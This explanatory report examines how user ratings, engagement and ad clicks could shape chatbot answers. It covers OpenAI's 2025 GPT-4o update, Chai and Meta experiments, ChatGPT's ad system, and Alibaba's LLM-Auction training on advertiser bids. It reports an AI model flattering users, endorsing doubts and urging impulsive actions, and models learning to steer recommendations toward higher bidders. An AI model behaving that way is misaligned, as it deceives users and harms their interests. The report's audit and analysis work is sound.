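On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

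OpenAI already combined several rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It said the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. Meta's experiment varied only the weight on hearts, whereas OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the effect came from user feedback.

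Before the launch, standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April, four days after the launch.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, and people who enjoy flattery approve of a flattering model. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with shoppers' early ratings in their simulated shop. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

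Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce updates in more detail. These commitments don't include ending training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company still describes as a useful signal.

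### Conversation length at Chai

A smaller company, Chai Research, had tried something similar two years earlier. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. They used it to choose the highest-scoring of several candidate replies (best-of-N selection), without changing the chatbot's weights.

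Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. The baseline was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model the company had fine-tuned on novels, so a modern assistant might have less room to improve. Training the reward model on more data increased the gains, and with 24 million examples conversations were about 50% longer.

Irvine and colleagues described this selection as a first step towards PPO. They wanted eventually to alternate between retraining the chatbot and retraining the reward model, each time on the latest conversations.

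Chai and Meta both wanted satisfied users who would return, but the signals they chose pushed their chatbots in opposite directions. Chai's reward favoured replies that kept people talking, while the heart reactions Meta used favoured replies that said goodbye.

### How the signals differ

| Signal | When the person gives it | What it mostly records |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an ad | Before seeing what is behind it | Interest in the offer |
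| Heart on a reply | After reading the reply | Warmth, often at the end of a chat |
| Thumbs up or down | After reading the reply | Approval or annoyance |
| Another message | After reading the reply | A wish to continue |

People give hearts and thumbs after reading the text, so these signals should be better than clicks at catching empty teasers. An assistant that promised a surprising answer and then gave a dull one would get few hearts. But all four signals usually arrive before the person knows whether the advice was good. Someone can warmly thank an assistant for explaining a tax rule and learn a year later that the explanation was wrong.

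Clicking an ad also takes people to a page they want to see, but giving a reply a heart or a thumbs-up gets them nothing, so ratings are rare and unrepresentative. In the AdLlama trial, about 31 impressions in a thousand led to a click, while at Meta one reply in a thousand got a heart. Hearts are so rare that the lack of one means very little. A thumbs-down is more informative because it distinguishes an unhappy user from one who gave no feedback.

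An ad click can bring in money directly, while the commercial value of a heart depends on whether happy users stay. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

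These are correlations, and the gains in the live test were tiny by comparison. The 28% increase amounted to 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held at that scale, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%. The test shows that Meta can train for hearts, but not that it kept more users by doing so.

### May companies train assistants on ad data?

To train its assistant on ad results, a company would need access to the records and terms that permit the use. In Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on 16 December 2025, the section on developing "AI at Meta" lists public content, people's interactions with its AI features, and information from partners and other third parties. For several other purposes, Meta also lists the content that people view or interact with. That category includes ads, according to a fuller copy of the policy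 kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas. Meta left the category out of the section on AI development, so that section does not seem to cover clicks on Facebook ads.

Other wording in the policy is more permissive. Meta's examples of partner information include "the ads you see and how you interact with them", which might cover ads in other companies' apps. Meta also allows itself to use ad interactions to improve its products, and it counts AI at Meta as one of them. Either reading of the policy is probably defensible, and neither shows what the company actually does.

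Meta's policy is clearer about hearts. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a summary for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, Naidu (2025) notes that the interactions Meta collects include the feedback people give its AI. Meta may therefore use hearts to develop its models.

Meta's transparency page on training data doesn't mention ad performance, but this is only limited evidence that Meta AI wasn't trained on it. The page covers both Meta AI and "AI creative tools", and if those tools include the ad-text feature, the page omits the records that Jiang and colleagues used to train AdLlama. It does mention aggregate consumer information such as group-level statistics, a description that would fit click-through rates.

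Meta has widened the range of user data it trains on. In *Privacy Matters* (2023), Meta stated that the foundation training of Llama 2 had included no Meta user data, though its new consumer features did use information from its products. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on EU adults' public posts and on people's questions to Meta AI. Europeans can object to the use of their public data.

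Microsoft has been more explicit about ads. Its privacy FAQ for the Copilot assistant has listed interactions with ads on Microsoft's services among the data it uses to train AI, and users can opt out. That permits training on ad clicks, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft has ever rewarded Copilot for writing text that gets them. Ad records can also help a model learn which products are relevant to which searches. OpenAI and Google train on consumers' conversations unless people opt out, but that doesn't establish what either company may do with ad results.

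A company can also use ad data without training on it. Meta's policy lets it personalize AI at Meta with a person's activity, including the ads they interact with. If someone often clicked on ads for running shoes, Meta could put that fact into the assistant's prompt, which might change the answer without changing the model's weights.

### From chats to ads

Data does flow in the other direction. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads it shows them. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might then see ads for hiking boots. Meta said that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month (Meta, 2025).

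Meta excludes some subjects from ad targeting, including health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and trade union membership. It uses chats from a WhatsApp account to personalize someone's other accounts only if they have linked the accounts in its Accounts Center. The change initially applied in "most regions".

EPIC, an American privacy group, called for the Federal Trade Commission to oversee the practice and for Meta to suspend it. The group objected that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose this use of chats until October 2025, and then sent users only a short email.

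Using chats to choose who sees an ad doesn't train the model that writes it, but it could indirectly affect ad text. If conversations about hiking change who sees a bootmaker's ads, they also change who clicks, and Meta could later build preference pairs from those clicks. Meta has not described doing this.

### People and tools

The two Meta papers come from different parts of the company. The work on hearts came from the Meta GenAI group, while Jiang and colleagues thank the teams responsible for "Monetization GenAI" and for creative tools and guidance. The papers have no names in common in their author lists or acknowledgements. Two papers aren't enough to establish how separate the groups were in practice. Both projects started from Llama models and used the same basic method, a reward model with a KL penalty.

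There is better evidence that the ad researchers want others to use their method. They suggest that companies could train customer-support agents on resolution rates or satisfaction scores, and teaching software on test scores. They also suggest using the method for public campaigns on vaccination or energy use. Nikulkov presented it to engineers in 2025 as a way to turn generic models into customized ones. One of the five authors had left Meta by the time the paper came out, and researchers take their knowledge of training with them when they change jobs. Outsiders don't know whether any of this expertise, or any shared code, has gone into Meta AI.

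Reward models and PPO had been public for years, and were standard for training assistants, before Meta used them to train AdLlama to write ads. An assistant team that had a metric and decided to train on it could therefore do so without learning the method from Meta.

### What developers promise about persuasion

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy and prohibits steering users towards an agenda through manipulation or selective use of facts. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though the Model Spec was in force, so a written principle offers limited protection unless the company also tests whether its models follow it.

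OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion differently in their frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI tracked it in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when it revised the framework and left persuasion to its Model Spec and to limits on how customers may use its products. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework to address models that could be misused to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

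A framework of that kind might flag a model as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It would probably not flag an assistant that had become slightly more likely to recommend purchases, because no single conversation would do severe harm. Rules about the reward would address this smaller change more directly. A developer could publish which user signals it trains on and how heavily it weights them, as Han and colleagues did for their three test versions.

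### What an outsider could detect

Someone with access to two versions of an assistant can send both the same prompts and compare the answers. This takes relatively few replies if the symptom is already known. At the 80% power used earlier for ad tests, detecting the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would take about 620 replies from each version, and detecting the rise to 2.0% would take about 1,280.

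It is hard to know what to measure when looking for commercial influence. OpenAI had full access to its model and still missed the sycophancy because nobody had built a test for it. An outsider could check how often an assistant recommends buying something, and whether it names particular brands or mentions drawbacks. A subtler effect might go unnoticed for months, and by then the company may have withdrawn the earlier version needed for comparison.

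Finding a change would not reveal its cause either. A more cheerful assistant could result from training on heart reactions or thumbs ratings, from warmer example texts, or from a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by editing the system prompt, which improved the model's behaviour before any change to its weights. Wording that wins clicks is also common in ordinary web writing, so a model could pick it up without any ad data.

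Researchers can sometimes show that a document was in a model's training data by getting the model to reproduce it. This might reveal that a company had fine-tuned its assistant on winning ads. It would not reveal the use of a reward model built from clicks, because the assistant would be trained on scores for its own text, not on ads it could reproduce. To learn whether clicks were part of the reward, an outsider would need the company's training records, a disclosure like OpenAI's, or an employee willing to talk.

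## Could clicks on ads in chatbots come to shape the answers?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, first with logged-in American adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. By the end of August the ads were available in more than 40 countries, and more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company now collects ad clicks in the same conversations where its assistant gives advice, so it has the data it would need to train the assistant on those clicks. It promises that ads do not influence the answers, and there appears to be no public evidence that they do.

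### How an ad reaches a conversation

If the bookshop owner advertises in ChatGPT, she supplies the title, description, image and link herself. She can also add a context hint, a note describing the conversations her ad would suit. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, a help page for advertisers, recommends submitting many versions, each with a different angle. OpenAI's tool can fill in a draft using text from her website, but it doesn't use AI to write new copy.

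OpenAI's system may still add some text of its own. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that the system writes a short introduction to each ad. *How ChatGPT serves ads*, an outsider's analysis of ChatGPT's network traffic, found a field called "preamble" in the ad data, though it was empty in the published example. If clicks trained the model that writes these introductions, ChatGPT would have a small version of AdLlama, but there is no public sign of that so far.

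OpenAI matches ads to conversations with a separate language model it calls the orchestrator. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* summarizes a 21 October post in which two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the process. The orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might search for shoes suitable for a hiking trip. The ad system retrieves ads that fit the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best ones in an auction. It often shows no ad, which the engineers consider normal.

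The matching can be crude. In the traffic analysis, someone planning a trip to Beijing got an ad for Chinese food delivery.

The other information the system uses about a person depends on their country and settings. With personalization on, it can use past chats and interactions with ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) described a version that uses only the current topic, rough location and type of device until the user opts in to personalization. OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about sensitive subjects such as a user's own health, and it gives advertisers total views and clicks, but not chats.

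The auction is "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, another help page. The page gives no formula, but in a common version each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its predicted CTR. Suppose a large bookseller bids $5 per click with a predicted CTR of 1%, and our bookshop bids $3 with a predicted CTR of 2.5%. Their scores are 5 cents and 7.5 cents per impression, so the bookshop wins. It pays $2 per click, just enough to match the large bookseller's score.

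OpenAI's formula evidently includes more than this. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for its ads, told AdExchanger in *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the system predicts clicks and conversions. A brand's popularity and the quality of its landing page can also matter, he said. According to Awan, the orchestrator first checks whether an ad would be useful to the user and only then considers its value to the advertiser.

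### From paying for views to paying for sales

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | US test begins; advertisers pay per impression |
| About 20 April | Advertisers can pay per click |
| 5 May | OpenAI announces pay-per-click bidding and a self-service tool, and says it has recently launched conversion tracking |
| By early July | Some advertisers can have the system aim for likely conversions |
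| 31 August | Most campaigns bid on clicks or outcomes |
| September | Sponsored Agents launch, letting users chat with a brand's own agent |

The April date comes from David Dugan, OpenAI's head of ads, who said in Digiday's *‘There’s two ways to build these platforms’* that pay-per-click arrived ten weeks after launch. In mid-April, Digiday's *A closer look at OpenAI’s ads manager* still listed pay-per-click as "coming soon". OpenAI had promised conversion bidding for June, and *ChatGPT Conversion Campaigns* describes an advertiser getting it after what "felt like a long wait".

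These changes matter because OpenAI now earns money from clicks. When advertisers paid per impression, OpenAI earned the same amount for showing an ad whether or not anyone clicked it. Under click billing, it earns nothing until someone clicks, so better click predictions immediately bring in more money. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) also describes a click as "a meaningful signal" that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward.

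Conversion tracking adds data about what people do after they click. In the traffic analysis, clicking an ad set a 30-day cookie on the shop's website, and tracking code there reported product views to OpenAI. When an advertiser chooses conversion bidding with click billing, the system favours people who are likely to buy, but the advertiser pays for every click.

### How well the ads work

There is still little good evidence on how well ads in chatbots work. In August, OpenAI reported that one online shop had made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. It also cited a technology partner's report that more than 80% of visits from ChatGPT ads were by new customers. OpenAI chose both examples and didn't describe either as a randomized experiment, so some of those sales might have happened without the ads. Even if the ads caused them all, a shop that keeps 30 cents of each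 dollar of sales after paying for its stock would get back only 90 cents for each dollar it spent on ads, and so lose money.

Independent reporting on ChatGPT ads is mixed. In May, Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* found that many early campaigns barely ran. One advertiser had spent $2,500 of a planned $250,000 after four weeks. Another agency's client got results close to those of its Google search ads on non-brand keywords. That is encouraging, but it is only one client, and the test predated OpenAI's own measurement tools. In November, Osmundson advised advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (2026) to judge the ads by qualified leads and sales, because cheap clicks can mislead.

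Even so, the business is growing quickly. OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion within 200 days. Its reported targets are $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business*. The research firm eMarketer expected OpenAI to fall about 90% short of the $100 billion target, although its estimate covered only the United States.

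### Three uses of a click

A company with a chatbot and ads could train three different models on clicks.

| What the clicks train | What changes for the user | Documented in products? |
|---|---|---|
| The model that ranks ads | Which ad appears beside the answer | Yes, in ChatGPT and on Facebook |
| The model that writes ads | The wording of the ad | Yes, at Meta and Alibaba, but not in ChatGPT |
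| The model that writes answers | The advice itself | No, only in research |

A click-trained ranker affects the assistant least. The ranker might learn that people who ask about insomnia click on ads for novels, and show them more of those ads, while the advice on insomnia stays the same. A click-trained ad writer could make the ad more tempting or less accurate, with the risks described earlier, but users can still see that it is an ad. If the model that writes the answers is trained on clicks, there may be no separate ad for users to discount. The assistant could learn to recommend a bedtime novel because those recommendations had earned money.

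Sponsored Agents don't fit neatly into the table. After clicking an ad, a user can question an agent that draws its answers from material chosen by the brand, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. The user knows that a brand sponsors the agent, but the ad is a conversation, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. If a company trained such agents on sales, it would be training them to persuade people in conversation, even if it never trained its main assistant on clicks. OpenAI has not announced any training of this kind.

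### Training the answer on clicks and bids

The clearest design for training a chatbot's answers comes from Alibaba's shopping business. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing products attach ads outside the chatbot's response. It proposes putting the ads inside the response and using the language model as the auction.

The model's prompt contains the user's question, a profile of the user, every candidate ad and each advertiser's bid. The model then writes an answer that mentions whichever ads it has learned to include. Training alternates between two steps.

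In the first step, users see answers from the current model, and a click predictor learns from how they respond to estimate the chance that a user will click each ad in a given answer. Unlike a typical ad ranker, it takes the whole answer as input, so it can learn that a recommendation gets more clicks after a helpful explanation than at the start.

In the second step, the language model writes five answers to each question, and each one gets the reward

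Σ (bid × predicted chance of a click) − penalty

The sum covers all the ads in the answer, and the penalty applies to answers with too many ads or formatting errors. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over each answer that trails it by more than a set margin. The cycle repeats with new clicks. This should limit overoptimization better than AdLlama's single round of training, because the predictor keeps being trained on clicks on the model's newest text.

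Suppose someone asks a chatbot for quiet headphones. One answer recommends a pair that suits them well, whose maker bid 30, and the user has an 80% chance of clicking. Another recommends a worse match, whose maker bid 90, and the chance of a click is 40%. Multiplying the bid by the chance of a click gives the first answer a score of 24 and the second a score of 36, so training favours the second even though the user is half as likely to click on it.

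Zhao and colleagues' stated objective penalizes KL divergence from the original model, but their DPO loss compares each new model only with the one from the previous round. The model can therefore move a little further from the original each round, and the loss doesn't penalize the total drift.

### What the simulated trial found

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 100 real ads from a shopping platform. Another language model simulated 3,000 users, writing five questions for each and choosing which ads to click. They drew the bids at random between 1 and 100. They compared their method with the untrained model, with an auction that picks the ads before the answer is written (RAG-Auction), and with one that generates several answers and selects among them (MOSAIC).

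| Method | Ads per answer | Share of ads clicked | Clicks per answer | Revenue per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.42 | 44% | 1.96 | 70 |
| RAG-Auction | 2.98 | 44% | 1.31 | 82 |
| MOSAIC | 3.33 | 55% | 1.85 | 107 |
| LLM-Auction | 2.44 | 76% | 1.86 | 171 |
| LLM-Auction with direct feedback instead of predictions | 2.62 | 92% | 2.40 | 223 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that revenue was 60% higher than with MOSAIC while the answers contained fewer ads, which is a real advantage for users. Nearly all the extra revenue came from a rise in the average price of a click, from 58 to 92. Multiplying the first two columns shows that the number of clicks per answer hardly changed.

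Advertisers in the simulation paid what they bid, so an average of 92 per click means the model had learned to direct users to the highest bidders. A model that ignored bids would have averaged about 50, and one that chose only among the top sixth of bidders would have averaged about 92. In another test, raising an ad's bid had no meaningful effect on its clicks before training, but after three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

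The exact figures probably wouldn't hold for real users. The simulated users clicked 44% of the ads even in the untrained model's answers, compared with about 3% of impressions in the AdLlama trial. Zhao and colleagues call their simulation a controlled sandbox, not a substitute for real feedback, and report that in a small check its clicks agreed with human judgements well above chance. The direction of the result depends less on how realistic the users are, because the reward includes the advertisers' bids. Any model that learned to maximize that reward would favour advertisers who bid more, unless differences in click rates outweighed the differences in bids.

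The trial's main measures were revenue, reward and clicks, not the quality of the advice. The reward penalized too many ads and bad formatting but not false claims or poor recommendations. A company could add terms for accuracy, bias and trust, as Zhao and colleagues say, but Baidu's experience with RELATE suggests that such terms can reduce the predicted commercial gain.

Advertisers can also affect the answers of a model that isn't trained on clicks. In RAG-Auction, money determines which products the model has to mention, and in MOSAIC it helps determine which finished answer the user sees. A promise not to train an assistant on clicks would therefore be weaker than OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence its answers.

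### Would users notice?

*LLM-Auction* doesn't show whether people would recognize ads in an answer, because it marked each ad with a special format so that the simulated user would spot it. It also stopped the model from rewording the ads' titles. A commercial chatbot might label its ads clearly too, but a label on a sponsored link wouldn't reveal that the surrounding paragraph had been written to make the link attractive, or that the answer had left out a better product whose maker bid less.

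People may find it hard to tell from advice alone whether it is commercially biased. The shoppers in the *RLHS* experiment couldn't tell until they learned what they had bought. Users of an assistant trained on ad clicks would have the same difficulty, because someone who gets a plausible recommendation for headphones doesn't see the answer they would have received without the ads.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that separate, labelled ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed them. OpenAI didn't say how it measured trust or how large an effect it could have detected. The test was also small at the time, and many eligible users had seen few or no ads. Even a precise result wouldn't show how users would react to ads inside the answers, or whether the answers deserved their trust.

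*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether a company has tuned its answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or process. An independent auditor could test this better than users can by asking the same questions with different sets of advertisers and bids, and comparing the recommendations. If the advertisers were assigned at random, a consistent change in the answers would show that ads influenced them, whatever the mechanism.

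### How ad income could matter without a click reward

A company could keep clicks out of its training and still let ad income influence the assistant through its choice of which version to release. Suppose it builds ten equally helpful candidates whose ad revenue per user varies with a standard deviation of 1%. If it always released the one with the highest revenue, it would gain about 1.5% each time. After five releases, each built on the last winner, revenue per user would be about 8% higher, and the model would have changed in whatever ways produced that increase.

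Some of those changes might be good, since a model that understands what people want would probably help the ad system find a suitable product. Others might be bad, such as a habit of treating personal problems as shopping problems. The A/B test would record a gain in both cases.

It is not publicly known whether any company includes ad revenue in such tests. In its ad principles, published shortly before the launch, OpenAI says that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. This rules out choosing a model that earns more at users' expense. It is less clear whether OpenAI could choose between two versions that look equally good to users by picking the one that earns more. That version could still be worse, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update was despite looking good in an A/B test.

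Ads could also shape the answers by giving companies a reason to lengthen conversations, since each new message is another chance to show an ad. Advertisers told Digiday in May that a follow-up question often brought a second ad. A model that ends its answers by offering more help could therefore bring in more ad revenue than one that only answers the question. OpenAI's principle on time spent covers this, and Awan says the company isn't using ads to keep people in ChatGPT longer. The commitment matters because a company can make conversations longer, as Chai did in its experiment by choosing replies that kept people talking.

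Better ad matching reduces OpenAI's need to steer conversations towards shopping, because it lets the company earn more without changing the answers. Dugan estimated that about 20% of ChatGPT queries have direct commercial intent, according to Marketing Dive. The ad system can also find ads for many of the others, such as an ad for a graphic design service when someone is formatting a résumé.

OpenAI's rules for advertisers already allow a smaller influence. Advertisers must give two of OpenAI's web crawlers, one for ads and one for search, access to their landing pages. An advertiser that had blocked the search crawler would have to let it in, which could make its page easier for ChatGPT to find and cite. The effect on answers is likely to be slight, because most shops want to appear in search results and probably allow the crawler already.

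### How much to trust the separation

The technical evidence supports OpenAI's account. The orchestrator works separately from the model that writes the answers, and the traffic analysis found that ads arrive as distinct objects in the data, not as part of the model's text. An advertiser therefore probably can't pay to change a particular answer today. But this evidence doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model or chose which version to release.

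OpenAI also lets users ask ChatGPT about an ad they have just seen. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said this would "reinforce neutrality", according to MediaPost's *Simo*. It could do so if ChatGPT tells people when an advertised product is a bad choice for them. Researchers could test this by asking ChatGPT about the same products when they are advertised and when they are not.

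OpenAI says it optimizes answers for "what's most helpful to you", and it has separately described an ad click as a sign that an ad helped someone. A company that accepted both statements could persuade itself that training answers on clicks would make them more helpful. OpenAI hasn't made that argument, which would be hard to reconcile with its flat statement that ads don't influence answers.

There are reasons to expect pressure on the boundary between ads and answers. OpenAI said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and one of its job postings mentions native and conversational ad formats and integrating ads into the core ChatGPT experience. An anonymous guide, *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, says that *The Information* reported in December 2025 on internal mock-ups in which sponsored content could get priority in answers, and that OpenAI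 denied these reflected its plans. It also says that the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned two days after the ads launched and criticized them in *The New York Times*. None of this shows that OpenAI has changed its answers for advertisers.

Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice president, said in October that the company would protect consumer trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* responded by listing earlier pledges by Facebook and Google that look worse in hindsight. The pledge would be easier to believe if OpenAI published the measures it uses to choose between model versions and let outsiders confirm that ad revenue isn't one of them.

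### What other companies do

Google and Microsoft show ads from advertisers' existing campaigns in their AI products, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers. Google shows them in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Microsoft shows them in Copilot. Both companies therefore started with large advertising systems and years of click records, while OpenAI had to build its own. They have more data than OpenAI for any of the three kinds of training, though this doesn't show that they use it to train the models that write the answers.

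Google also gives advertisers an approximation of the user's intent for searches in AI Mode, while OpenAI doesn't plan to report either prompts or inferred intent. OpenAI's approach is better for privacy, but it makes it harder for advertisers to check where their ads appeared.

As the previous section described, Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to choose which ads to show them elsewhere in its apps. These conversations have commercial value even without ads in the chat, so Meta could benefit from an assistant that encourages people to reveal what they want to buy.

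Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial criticizing ads in AI products, and the search company Perplexity tried selling ads but has given it up. Either could change course, as OpenAI did. In 2024, less than two years before ChatGPT began showing ads, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026).
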